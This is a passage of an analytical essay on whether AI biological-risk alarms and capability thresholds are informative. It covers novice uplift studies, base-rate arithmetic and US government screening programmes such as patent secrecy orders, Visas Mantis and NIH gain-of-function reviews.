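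The knowledge part was also very easy to pass. The researchers based their WMDP expert standard of 60.5% on two specialists who answered without looking anything up. All 18 models beat it, including those with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The researchers themselves cite earlier studies in which models gave people no significant advantage over the internet, even though GPT-4 had scored between 60% and 75% on WMDP. In their summary, they claim only that they cannot rule out that most of the models belong in the warning zone.

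None of the 18 models crossed their other biology line, which was set at experts' ability to find and fix mistakes in ordinary laboratory protocols. Experts averaged 41.3% errors over two tests, and the best model, o4-mini, averaged about 45%. Several models came close, and the researchers warn that better prompting might have taken some across. The test of hazardous knowledge, by contrast, raised an alarm for nearly every model. We would expect the reverse if breadth caused the constant alarms.

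### Fixed and moving baselines

Anthropic's current policy has a separate threshold, CB-2, for novel weapons. To meet it, a model would have to replace one of the few hundred world-leading specialists that a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes would otherwise have to recruit. The model would also have to help the team from design through to deployment of a weapon at least as harmful as COVID-19. Another threshold, CB-1, covers help with known weapons, for which Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3.

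Of the alarms in this record, CB-2 is the closest in purpose to a broad proxy, because it concerns weapons that don't exist yet. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but that it had not crossed CB-2. In September, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 5.5, then its strongest model, had not crossed CB-2 either. So the critics are wrong that every alarm of this kind goes off for every capable model.

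The absence of an alarm also calls for some caution, because Anthropic sells these models and decides whether they cross the threshold. Two weeks before the June judgement, it had revised the threshold's wording to more closely match the danger it had in mind.

Reflection AI gave Beam its lowest biological rating, "Limited", on different grounds. The rating means that, compared with similar open-weight models, a model does not materially change the balance between attackers and defenders or materially add to the threats people face.

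Comparing models in this way is reasonable when deciding whether to publish one more, because withholding a model protects nobody if an attacker can already download a similar one, such as Kimi K3. But the comparison has a serious flaw as a warning, because the baseline rises whenever a better open model comes out. If each new model gives attackers 5% more help than the best one before it, and everybody agrees that 5% is immaterial, the help will have doubled after 15 releases without any model setting off the alarm.

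Two of Anthropic's rules avoid this problem. CB-2 compares a team using the new model with a team that has only the best models of 2023, so the comparison doesn't shift with each release. The 2024 policy required a full assessment once a model was notably more capable than the last one fully assessed, so small improvements would add up until they triggered a new assessment. A fourfold increase in effective compute, which counts better training methods as well as raw computing power, was enough to require one.

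Reflection AI also ran a small trial in which twenty people without science backgrounds had five hours to plan how to reconstruct a historical pandemic virus, ten using Beam and ten using Kimi K3. Nobody did any laboratory work. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but one person earned about 85% of the Kimi K3 group's points. Eight of the ten people using Kimi K3 scored zero, as did nine of the ten using Beam.

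The trial can't support Reflection AI's conclusion that neither model gives novices material uplift. It had no group working without AI, so it couldn't measure how much either model helps beyond what the internet already provides. With ten people per group, it would also miss all but a very large effect. One novice in ten did fairly well, which might matter when the concern is a rare catastrophe, or might mean only that this participant was unusually able.

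### Did the models give novices real uplift?

Two larger studies from February 2026 do have comparison groups, and they tested models of about the same generation as those that set off Anthropic's and OpenAI's alarms. One took place at computers and the other in a laboratory.

In the computer-based study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices questions and design tasks from eight benchmarks. Ten people without a scientific background worked through many written questions over two months, alternating between access to several AI models and access to only the internet. Another 47 people, who had technical backgrounds and programming experience, typically did one longer task each, with or without AI. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

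AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The odds of a correct answer rose by a factor of 4.16, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. On three of the four benchmarks with expert results, novices with AI did better than experts without it.

| Test | Novices, internet only | Novices with AI | Experts, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
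| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | not given here | 25.3% | 32.5% |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | none |

The comparison with experts makes the novices look somewhat better than they are, since experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so some of the novices' gain may come from copying the models' good answers.

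Long-Form Virology was the exception. Everyone who attempted this task received the key scientific paper on the method, and AI made no significant difference. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the paper provided much of the knowledge that AI helps people find in other tasks. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to help, so we shouldn't rely too heavily on this result.

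In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) had 153 novices do laboratory tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic material. They randomly assigned the participants to use either AI and the internet or the internet alone. The main outcome was completing the core sequence of tasks, which 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet group did. The difference was not significant.

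The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks. The success rate for growing cells was 68.8% with AI and 55.3% without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

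This result is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because only nine people in the whole trial completed the sequence. If AI had truly doubled the completion rate, from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would have had little more than a one in four chance of detecting it. Detecting a doubling reliably would take about 320 people in each group.

The studies are consistent with each other because answering hard questions and doing the physical work are different steps. An alarm about the answers was correct, but one about the physical work was unproven, though not necessarily false.

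Neither study tested help with inventing a weapon, the danger most relevant to broad proxies. The nearest evidence on that is Anthropic's CB-2 judgement. Claude Opus 5.5 comes well after the models that could handle 2 to 8 hour software tasks, and Anthropic still thinks it can't replace a leading weapons specialist. If we read the software checkpoint as a warning of novel weapons, the warning had been active for most of a year by September 2026 without the danger arriving.

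### When an alarm never stops

Suppose developers release 20 models in one year, and one of them would give novices substantial uplift. A test flags that model and two of the 19 harmless ones. The hit rate is 100% and the false-alarm rate is about 10.5%, so the likelihood ratio is 9.5. A few years later, the test flags all 20 new models at the same threshold, whether or not they are dangerous. The hit rate and the false-alarm rate are then both 100%, so the likelihood ratio is 1.

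Models now exceed the test's threshold, which has stayed the same. When the alarm first went off, it distinguished a few new models from all earlier ones. It still distinguishes this year's models from those of several years ago, but it can't help anyone choose among this year's models.

A developer that keeps its safeguards on after the first alarm loses little if later models set it off too. The first alarm has already prompted the safeguards, and the useful next step is to set a higher threshold for the next danger, as Anthropic did with CB-2. But it is a mistake to keep treating each new alarm as fresh evidence, because a regulator learns almost nothing from the 30th model above 10^25 operations that it hadn't learned from the 20th.

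### Early alarms and false ones

An alarm is early if the danger arrives later and false if it never arrives. People can't tell which kind they have while they wait, and the burden is the same either way. But an early alarm gives a developer time to prepare, which matters because security takes months to build and nobody can recall a model once others have downloaded it.

A fair record requires setting a deadline beforehand and judging the danger by what people can do with the model when its safeguards are off. Counting attacks would not work, because a year without one may mean that the safeguards succeeded, that nobody tried, or that the model was harmless.

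The verdict on Anthropic's alarm of May 2025, with a deadline of two years, depends on what the alarm predicted. If the prediction was that models would help novices write plans and solve problems on paper, Zhang and colleagues' results support it. If it was that novices would make a dangerous virus in the laboratory, Hong and colleagues' trial of models from that generation does not support it, and the deadline is still seven months away. Models have improved a great deal since, but nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with the models of 2026. Reflection AI says it is in the early stages of running laboratory trials for more capable models.

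### Easy tests and hard tests

Much of the confusion over these alarms comes from treating a pass on an easy test as if it were as informative as a failure. In *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* (2024), Luca Righetti, who researches AI risk, argues that failing an easy test is reassuring, while passing it proves little. A model that can't answer textbook questions about viruses won't guide anyone through making one, but a model that can answer them may still be no more useful than the textbook.

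Passing such a test can be much weaker evidence of danger than failing it is of safety. If, hypothetically, 98% of dangerous models and 80% of harmless ones pass, a pass multiplies the odds of danger by 98 ÷ 80, or about 1.2, while a failure multiplies them by 2 ÷ 20, or one tenth. Someone who initially saw a 50% chance that a model was dangerous would raise that to 55% after a pass, but lower it to 9% after a failure.

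This explains much of the record above. WMDP could be used to rule out weak models but not to identify dangerous ones, and a test of general research skill has the same limitation.

Karnofsky proposes addressing this problem with "limit evals", demanding tests that come as close as safely possible to the dangerous task itself, so that a pass is hard to explain away. In a test for biological weapons risk, people with modest training might use a model to make something harmless by methods similar to those for a dangerous agent. If 60% of dangerous models and only 2% of harmless ones would pass, a pass multiplies the odds of danger by 30. A failure cuts the odds by only a little more than half, so the easy test is still useful. A developer can use it to clear weak models and save the hard test for the rest.

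The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues is close to a limit eval, and it shows how long one can take. They ran it in the summer of 2025 and published the results in February 2026, by which time newer models had replaced the ones they tested. A developer that waits for such a result will usually be acting on an old model, but acting on the easy test alone will restrict many models that never needed it. Anthropic and OpenAI chose to put safeguards in place first and keep testing afterwards.

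No limit eval can imitate the making of a weapon that nobody has invented. Testers could instead check whether a model can take a long, unfamiliar but harmless research project from first idea to working result, ideally in the laboratory. Passing would be much stronger evidence of inventive ability than a high exam score, but it would not show whether that ability extends to weapons.

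## What does an alarm tell you when real danger is rare?

If a positive test result multiplies the odds of danger by 30, danger is about 97% likely when the odds were even before the test, but only about 0.3% likely when they were 1 to 10,000. Critics of broad proxies can therefore argue that if danger is rare enough, nearly all alarms will be false, even with an accurate test.

### Nine true alarms and 5,000 false ones

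Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how this happens. Suppose a government screens N research projects and a share b of them is dangerous. Its test flags a share h of the dangerous projects and a share f of the harmless ones. The government then gets N × b × h true alarms and N × (1 − b) × f false ones. Dividing the true alarms by all the alarms gives the positive predictive value, and N cancels out:

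positive predictive value = (b × h) ÷ (b × h + (1 − b) × f)

Suppose that 10 of 100,000 projects are dangerous, and that the test has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. These figures are invented, but some measured figures are available from governments that have screened research.

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 9 | about 5,000 | about 5,009 |
| No alarm | 1 | about 94,990 | about 94,991 |
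| Total | 10 | 99,990 | 100,000 |

Nine of about 5,009 alarms are true, or roughly one in 560 (0.18%). The test is still a good one, with a d-prime of about 2.9, and a flagged project is 18 times as likely to be dangerous as an average one. Most alarms are false because there are 9,999 harmless projects for every dangerous one, so the 5% of harmless projects that the test flags far outnumber the dangerous ones.

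The next table shows how the share of alarms that are true changes with the base rate and the false-alarm rate when the hit rate is 90%.

| Base rate | 5% false-alarm rate | 1% false-alarm rate | 0.1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.18% | 0.9% | 8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.8% | 8% | 47% |
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 48% | 90% |
| 1 in 10 | 67% | 91% | 99% |
| 1 in 2 | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |

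Catching more of the dangerous projects hardly changes these figures. Even a perfect hit rate raises the share of true alarms in the first example only from 0.18% to 0.20%. Cutting the false-alarm rate helps much more, but the rate has to be very low. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a test that catches 90% of dangerous projects can flag only about one harmless project in 11,000 if half of its alarms are to be true. That requires a d-prime of about 5.

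When danger is rare, screening a group in which it is ten times as common raises the share of alarms that are real about as much as cutting the false-alarm rate to a tenth. This is the arithmetical reason for monitoring fields where hazards are concentrated instead of all of science.

### The same problem in other fields

Psychologists faced this problem in the 1950s when using written tests to classify patients. Meehl and Rosen (1955) pointed out in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores* that a clinician can often make accurate predictions from base rates alone. They argued that a test is worth using only if it produces more correct decisions than the base rates would.

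The test in the 100,000-project example fails this standard badly. It classifies 95% of projects correctly, whereas declaring every project harmless would be correct 99.99% of the time. But counting correct decisions treats a missed weapon as no worse than a needless review, and hardly anyone would accept that. The test may still be worth using if a miss is sufficiently worse than a needless review.

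The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) applied the same arithmetic to the polygraph tests that US agencies use to screen employees for spying. The Council imagined 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, and a test with an area under the ROC curve of 0.90 (a d-prime of about 1.8), which it considered more accurate than a polygraph could be expected to be. It then calculated the results for two thresholds.

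| | Threshold set to catch most spies | Threshold set to limit false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail the test | 8 | 2 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Share of failures who are spies | 0.5% | 4.9% |

With the second threshold, the agency classifies more than 99.5% of its employees correctly, but eight of the ten spies pass.

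The National Research Council also calculated the results if 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty, took an equally accurate test. Between 83% and 98% of those who failed would be guilty, depending on the threshold. The test gives about 1,000 times as many false alarms for each liar caught when one person in 1,000 is a serious risk as when one in two is. The Council found that the base rate affected this ratio far more than either the threshold or the test's accuracy.

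It concluded that the polygraph wasn't accurate enough for agencies to rely on when screening employees, and that if they used it anyway, a failed test should lead only to a detailed investigation and never directly to action against the employee. Doctors occasionally screen for a rare disease with an imperfect test, but that test is far more accurate than the polygraph or can be followed by a better one, and there is no better test to follow a polygraph.

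A good second check can greatly raise the share of alarms that are true. Suppose reviewers re-examine the 5,009 flagged projects and correctly flag 90% of the dangerous ones while wrongly flagging 1% of the harmless ones. About 8 dangerous projects and 50 harmless ones would still be flagged, so 14% of the remaining alarms would be true. This assumes the two checks make unrelated mistakes. If both react to the name of a dangerous virus, a vaccine project that set off the first will probably set off the second too.

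Base rates are even lower in computer security. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small computer network that logs a million records of activity a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in about ten records, so only one record in 50,000 comes from an intrusion. Even a detector that catches every one of those records can falsely flag no more than 1 in 100,000 harmless records if two-thirds of its alarms are to be true. If it falsely flags 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms are true.

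Axelsson compared this requirement with published tests of real detectors. Detectors that look for anything unusual could catch new kinds of attack, but their false-alarm rates were at least ten times too high. The best of the detectors that look for signatures of known attacks came close to the requirement. However, in the most ambitious evaluation, which the US military research agency DARPA commissioned, detection rates fell sharply when the attacks were new. Choosing between broad and narrow proxies may involve a similar trade-off, although a broad proxy looks for research skill, which is very different from unusual behaviour.

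### Requests, projects and people

The base-rate argument applies well to requests, research projects and people, because each group contains a few dangerous cases among a huge number of harmless ones. Suppose that one biology question in 100,000 comes from somebody trying to build a weapon. A filter that caught 90% of those questions and blocked only 1% of the harmless ones would still block about 1,100 harmless questions for each dangerous one it caught.

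A developer can raise the base rate by watching only suspicious users, but perhaps not by enough to make most alarms correct. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a search through 30 days of activity associated with what the company calls adversarial state institutions, which found roughly 35 distinct research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some had notable potential for misuse. If every effort had raised an alarm, most of the alarms would have been false, even though Anthropic had singled out this group.

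The base rate also depends on the unit of screening. In Axelsson's example, only one record in 50,000 belongs to an intrusion, but intrusions happen every day. An alarm that went off each morning to signal an intrusion that day would always be correct, but it would be useless because the security officer already knows there will be intrusions and needs help finding them.

### Why models are different

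A regulator might have to judge 20 leading models in a year, compared with 100,000 research projects. The smaller number makes false alarms much easier to handle, because at a false-alarm rate of 5% there would be about one a year, and a team of experts could spend months investigating it. It doesn't make an alarm more likely to be true, since the number of cases cancels out of Bayes' rule.

The base rate of danger is also likely to be higher among models than among projects. Dangerous projects are rare largely because few people want to build a weapon capable of mass killing, whereas a model's danger depends on what it can do, and every leading developer is trying to make its models more capable. The leading models' nearly identical scores on Reflection AI's pathogen test suggest that models from different companies have similar abilities. If one leading model could provide substantial uplift,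 several others probably could too, or soon will.

The base rate can change quickly. Anthropic says tests of its 2025 models, such as Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, clearly showed that they were well short of being able to meaningfully help a sophisticated user carry out dangerous biological research. (The safeguards it switched on for Opus 4 addressed a different risk, that the model could help people with only basic training.) The company says it can no longer give the same assurance about its current models.

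That statement expresses uncertainty and doesn't show that the current models are dangerous, but it makes a base rate of 1 in 10,000 hard to defend for the next leading model. If the base rate is 1 in 10, 67% of the alarms from the test in the first example are true. If it is 1 in 2, 95% are. If models keep improving, the base rate may approach 1, and almost every alarm would then be true.

The base rate could also stay low. Uplift is the help a model gives beyond what other available means provide, and those means improve too. Laboratory work might remain the main obstacle for attackers however good the models' advice becomes, or developers might get better at keeping hazardous knowledge out of their models.

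If most new models are dangerous, even a test that flags every model will give mostly true alarms, though its likelihood ratio is still 1. As models improve, the problem becomes less that most alarms are false and more that the alarm goes off for everything.

A true alarm about a model can also lead to many false alarms about requests. If a developer responds by filtering biology questions, the filter may block a thousand harmless questions for each dangerous one, because the base rate of danger is much lower for questions than for models. That is a serious drawback and a good reason to consider other responses, such as better protection against theft of the model, which wouldn't block any questions.

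### A base rate nobody can count

The base rates in the examples so far are assumptions. Axelsson acknowledges that his are subjective, and the National Research Council says that the actual base rate is never known in any kind of screening. It can still be possible to set rough limits on the rate. The Council counted one major spy caught among perhaps 100,000 agents in the FBI's history. It argued that even if there were ten times as many serious threats as the press had reported, the rate in US security agencies would almost certainly be far below 1%.

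When nobody has found a dangerous case, statisticians often use the "rule of three". Suppose reviewers examine n randomly chosen projects and find nothing dangerous. If the true base rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3 ÷ n. The reviewers can therefore be 95% confident that the base rate is below 3 ÷ n.

If the reviewers examine 3,000 projects and find nothing, the upper limit on the base rate is 1 in 1,000. With the test from the first example, at most about 1.8% of alarms would then be true. So even without knowing the exact base rate, they can conclude that nearly all alarms about projects are false. But they can't conclude that no project is dangerous, because a base rate of 1 in 1,000 would still mean 100 dangerous projects among 100,000.

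This reasoning assumes that reviewers recognise a dangerous project when they see one. If they recognise only one in ten, the limit rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, and as many as 15% of alarms could be true. We don't know how many they would recognise if the weapon had not been invented yet. If they would recognise none, 3,000 clean reviews provide no evidence about that danger. The reviews also cover past projects, and AI may change what future ones can achieve.

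The rule is almost useless for models. If 20 models have turned out to be harmless, the exact formula gives an upper limit of about 14% on the chance that the next one is dangerous, which is far too high to be reassuring. Even that limit assumes that the next model will resemble the previous 20, but it will probably be more capable than any of them.

Not knowing the base rate is therefore a much bigger problem for models than for projects. Whether one project in 1,000 is dangerous or one in a million, at least 98% of alarms from this test will be false, so it would be unreasonable to treat an alarm as proof. For models, one person could reasonably argue for a base rate of 1% and another for 50%. At 1%, 15% of alarms would be true, and at 50%, 95% would be, so the two could agree completely about the test and still disagree about what to do.

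Developers could make such disagreements easier to resolve by publishing the base rate they assume along with their test results. Meehl and Rosen complained in 1955 that base rates were "virtually never reported" for psychological tests, which made most of the tests difficult or impossible to evaluate.

### Alarms that nobody can check

To measure how many alarms are true, someone has to find out afterwards what the flagged users were actually doing. Anthropic's 2026 report shows how difficult this can be. The company closed the accounts in the five biology cases that Gounder discusses, but it does not claim that the scientists intended harm. Volz reported in the *New York Times* article *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that Anthropic could not tell whether the research had a legitimate purpose.

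In May 2026, Anthropic's filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants proposed to alter chikungunya, a virus spread by mosquitoes, in ways that would affect how it spreads and evades the immune system. Anthropic says similar research could help develop better vaccines but could also make the virus more dangerous. The application suggested that the researchers were civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute.

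The account closures don't show whether these alarms were true. The users had all bypassed controls that stop people in certain countries from using Claude, and Anthropic gives this as the reason for the ban in two cases, which involved venoms and toxins. Proving that someone broke a location rule is much easier than proving that they were working on a weapon.

Even the scientists might not know whether their work serves a weapons programme. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers. Most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive research, because nobody had told them the programme's overall goal. An investigator who questioned one of them might have heard an honest denial and wrongly recorded a false alarm.

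The same uncertainty applies when no alarm goes off. In one of the five cases, a user had Claude write an entire grant application on poxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The filter allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken the virus, although Anthropic notes that the findings would be equally useful for strengthening it. The filter also allowed most of the work on venoms and toxins, because Anthropic had designed it to keep novices away from known weapons. We can't say whether these were misses or correct rejections without knowing what the research was for.

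Responding to an alarm can make it even harder to check, because a developer that closes an account usually can't see what happens next. In the chikungunya case, the operator of the platform the researchers used returned within days, and Anthropic could then see from later documents that the project had gone beyond a funding proposal. The documents showed that the research was real but didn't reveal its purpose.

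Settled cases may give a misleading estimate of how often alarms are true. Suppose 5 of 100 alarms are true. Investigators confirm 4 of the true ones and clear 6 of the false ones, and the other 90 stay open. Then 40% of the settled alarms are true, compared with 5% of all alarms. The National Research Council found similar problems in field studies of the polygraph. Many had no clear, independent way of establishing who was lying, and in some, the test itself had influenced the outcome of the case. The Council concluded that such studies were highly likely to overestimate the polygraph's accuracy.

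In *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, Erbacher (2022) returns to Axelsson's argument and recommends analysing false alarms as thoroughly as true ones. In biology, this first requires a definition of danger that somebody can check. Experts can often judge whether a project could contribute to a weapon, even if they can't establish what the researchers intend. Testers can also send a filter invented requests they know to be dangerous and count how many it catches, though this measures its hit rate only for dangers they have thought of.

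Outside experts can't make that judgement about Anthropic's five cases, because the company withheld the names of the institutions and countries and details of the biological agents and techniques. It did so to protect scientists who may have done nothing wrong. A developer could instead let independent reviewers examine a random sample of flagged and unflagged cases in confidence. The reviewers could then publish how many were dangerous, how many were harmless and how many they couldn't classify.

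## What happened when governments screened science by field?

US agencies have screened science by field for more than 70 years, looking for work that might help an enemy or start an outbreak. Their records provide some real figures to compare with the invented ones in the Bayes arithmetic. But the agencies mostly recorded how much they flagged and how long people waited, and seldom published whether the flagged work was dangerous.

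### Secret patents

According to Inventors Digest, the US Patent and Trademark Office screens every application it receives and lets defence agencies inspect the ones in sensitive fields. If the head of an agency thinks publishing an invention would harm national security, the Office must impose a secrecy order. Under the rule in the Federal Register (2025), the Office then neither publishes the application nor grants the patent for as long as national security requires. The inventor may not reveal the invention during that time, but may claim compensation.

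The Office's own counts appear in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*.

| Fiscal year | New orders | New orders on private inventors | Orders rescinded | In force at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 45 | 21 | 8 | 5,915 |
| 2021 | 61 | 29 | 0 | 5,976 |
| 2022 | 87 | 1 | 6 | 6,057 |
| 2023 | 125 | 25 | 27 | 6,155 |
| 2024 | 356 | 0 | 40 | 6,471 |

Squires (2026), the Office's director, told Congress that it received about 475,233 new applications in fiscal 2025, 2% more than the year before. That implies roughly 466,000 applications in 2024, of which about one in 1,300 received a secrecy order. If the Office received a similar number in 2020, the rate then was about one in 10,000.

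American inventions are unlikely to have become eight times as sensitive in four years. The agencies may have changed how they apply their criteria, or defence contractors may have filed more applications. Outsiders can't tell which, because the current criteria are secret and the most recent list of sensitive categories that the public can read dates from 1971. The rise may also have been temporary. *Your patent sucks*, a video on secrecy orders, puts the total in force at 6,543 in fiscal 2025, a net increase of only 72.

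The government also learns nothing new from most secrecy orders. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the majority cover inventions the government sponsored, in its own laboratories or through contractors. For example, the Navy already knows about a sonar design it paid for when it classifies it. Orders on private inventions are closer to real alarms. They made up 76 of the 674 new orders in these five years, or about one for every 30,000 patent applications at recent volumes.

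An agency may rescind an order because the technology has become old or public, so a rescission isn't necessarily an admission of a false alarm. Keeping an order in force for decades doesn't prove that the invention was ever dangerous, either. In this programme, "dangerous" mostly means useful to a military, which is a much lower bar than a weapon capable of mass killing.

### Visas Mantis

Visas Mantis is a security check on foreigners whose planned work or study in the United States involves sensitive technology. In the early 2000s, consular officers compared an applicant's field with a "Technology Alert List", which included nuclear technology and, after 2002, urban planning. If they saw a match, they sent the case to Washington for the FBI and other agencies to check. The State Department counted roughly 1,000 checks in 2000 and 14,000 in 2002.

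The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined a random sample of checks on science students and scholars from April to June 2003 and found that they took an average of 67 days. Waits varied widely, and Government Executive's *Point of No Return* (2004) mentions one case that had been pending for 240 days. The article also describes Jiang, a 23-year-old student who went home to Beijing to see his parents after a year and a half away and was still stuck there more than three months later.

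Part of the delay was administrative and unrelated to the difficulty of the cases. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported that consular officers weren't sure when to request a check or what information to send. The State Department then added staff, gave officers clearer guidance and built an electronic tracking system. It also extended students' clearances from one year to four, so fewer students had to repeat the check. By November 2004 the average wait had fallen to about 15 days, according to GAO's *Border Security* (2005). Cases pending for more than 60 days fell from 410 in February 2004 to 63 that autumn.

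For every 1,000 applicants, total waiting time fell from about 184 years to about 41. The government achieved most of this reduction by resolving alarms faster. Critics of false alarms tend to overlook this kind of reform, which is easier than building a more accurate test.

We know less about what the checks found. FBI officials testified in 2003 that fewer than 1% of visa name checks turned up a person with possibly derogatory information, a figure that covers other visa programmes as well as Mantis. If it held for Mantis alone, finding one such person took at least 100 checks. Applicants' combined wait for 100 checks was about 18 years at the 2003 average waiting time and four years at the 2004 average. Such a finding was only a reason to look further, since the person might have been harmless. A spy with no FBI record would also have passed the check.

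Counting refusals would be a poor substitute for counting hits, because consular officers refuse many student visas for ordinary reasons, such as doubting that the applicant will go home after their studies. Even a refusal on security grounds shows only that the applicant was under suspicion.

The programme may also have had successes that a count of hits would not include. Someone planning to steal missile technology might have been deterred from applying for a visa to study it, which would be a success, or might have applied under a harmless-sounding field, which would be a miss. Neither would appear in the programme's records. If the FBI did find a spy, it might have preferred to watch him without disclosing that it had found him.

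In practice, the screening depended on nationality as well as field. Posts in China, Russia and Ukraine sent 71% of the requests, according to Government Executive's *Student visa screening process improvements cut clearance time* (2005). Some of that must reflect where science students come from, but we can't tell from the figures how well a list of fields would work on its own.

The harm to American science is harder to measure than the visa delays. The Foreign Service Journal (2004) quotes a letter warning that the country could not keep its scientific and economic lead if it became isolated. The prediction was reasonable, but nobody can tell from the Mantis figures how many students the screening drove away, because fees rose and other visa rules and competition from universities elsewhere changed in the same years.

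### Reviews of risky biology at NIH

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, has screened projects instead of people. In 2011 two teams announced that they had altered bird flu to spread through the air between ferrets. The government responded in 2012 with a policy on "dual-use research of concern", meaning life-science work that others could directly misapply to do serious harm. The policy covered 15 dangerous agents and toxins and seven kinds of experimental effect, such as making a pathogen resistant to treatment. It was a deliberately narrow proxy, because a project counted only if it involved both a listed agent and a listed effect.

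A further rule in 2017 required NIH to send a proposal to a committee in its parent department if NIH reasonably anticipated that the work would create, transfer or use a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential. By the end of 2022 the committee had reviewed three projects. NIH receives more than 50,000 grant applications a year, so the committee reviewed well under one in 10,000.

A number that low could mean that such research is very rare or that NIH referred too little of it. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) found that the rule set no standard for "reasonably anticipated", so the department could not be sure that it was seeing all the research it should. The three cases are therefore weak evidence of how often NIH should have referred research.

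### The pause of 2014

Between these two rules, in October 2014, the White House took the blunter step of halting federal funding for some "gain-of-function" research, which gives an organism a new or stronger property. The halt covered experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible. Zimmer and Anthes (2025) describe it as an early part of a dispute that has now lasted over a decade.

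*A Federal Ban on Making Lethal Viruses Is Lifted* (Donald McNeil, *New York Times*, 2017) reported that the pause stopped 21 projects. NIH later allowed 10 of them to resume, five on influenza and five on MERS. The others waited until NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, more than three years after it began.

The pause allowed exceptions for research urgently needed to protect public health or national security, so a project could have been exempted because it was valuable enough to continue despite its risk. The exemptions alone are therefore not enough to count all 10 exempted projects as false alarms, which would make nearly half of the alarms false. It also hasn't been proven that the 11 projects that stayed on hold were dangerous.

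There is also a disputed miss. U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* describes a grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a research organisation whose Chinese partners had combined parts of different bat coronaviruses. NIH staff flagged the next experiments in 2016, but an internal committee let them go ahead. U.S. Right to Know, a campaign group, regards this as a failure of oversight, while NIH has maintained that the work didn't meet the definition of gain-of-function research. The screening did raise an alarm, and the dispute is over whether the committee was right to dismiss it.

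### The review of 2025

On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against "dangerous gain-of-function research". The 2014 pause had named three kinds of virus, but this order used a broad definition. Under NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025), research on any infectious agent or toxin counts if it could have significant consequences for society and is meant to achieve, or does achieve, one of seven outcomes, such as making the agent more harmful, changing which hosts it can infect, or conferring resistance to useful drugs. NIH ended its support for such work in certain foreign countries and suspended support everywhere else, with no exceptions. NIH also gave grant holders 12 days to search their own projects for anything it had missed.

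Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns on HIV, tuberculosis and hepatitis C, counted more than 40 awards suspended by late July, including at least 22 that concerned tuberculosis. A letter from NIH to the White House listed another 172 for possible suspension. NIH funds roughly 50,000 competitive grants, so it had suspended or listed at least one in 240.

Twelve of the suspended tuberculosis awards fell under the clause on resistance to treatment and evading detection. According to Treatment Action Group, most of the suspended studies used common techniques to find the genes that let the bacterium resist antibiotics, survive treatment or hide from the immune system. Some aimed to weaken the bacterium. Such work can fall under the clause because finding out which gene confers resistance may involve making a resistant strain in the laboratory. But resistant tuberculosis already infects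 people worldwide, so another resistant strain in a secure laboratory may add little to what an attacker could find elsewhere.

Treatment Action Group and NIH agree on much of what happened inside the agency. Treatment Action Group cites a *Washington Post* report that NIH's deputy director, Matthew Memoli, overrode the agency's experts and added to the pause list nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that they considered safe. NIH describes the same decision as a correction in a statement that OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause* reproduces. According to NIH, its leaders had asked for every project that could meet the definition, but staff at its infectious disease institute "inappropriately" narrowed the list by deciding for themselves which projects did meet it, so Memoli ordered them to submit the whole list for a temporary pause.

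In signal detection terms, the staff and the leadership had the same evidence about the projects but chose different thresholds. Roughly a quarter of the suspended awards were false alarms if the staff were right, and about half were if Treatment Action Group is right about all the tuberculosis awards. The leadership could reply that none was a false alarm yet, since the pause only held the projects for a later decision.

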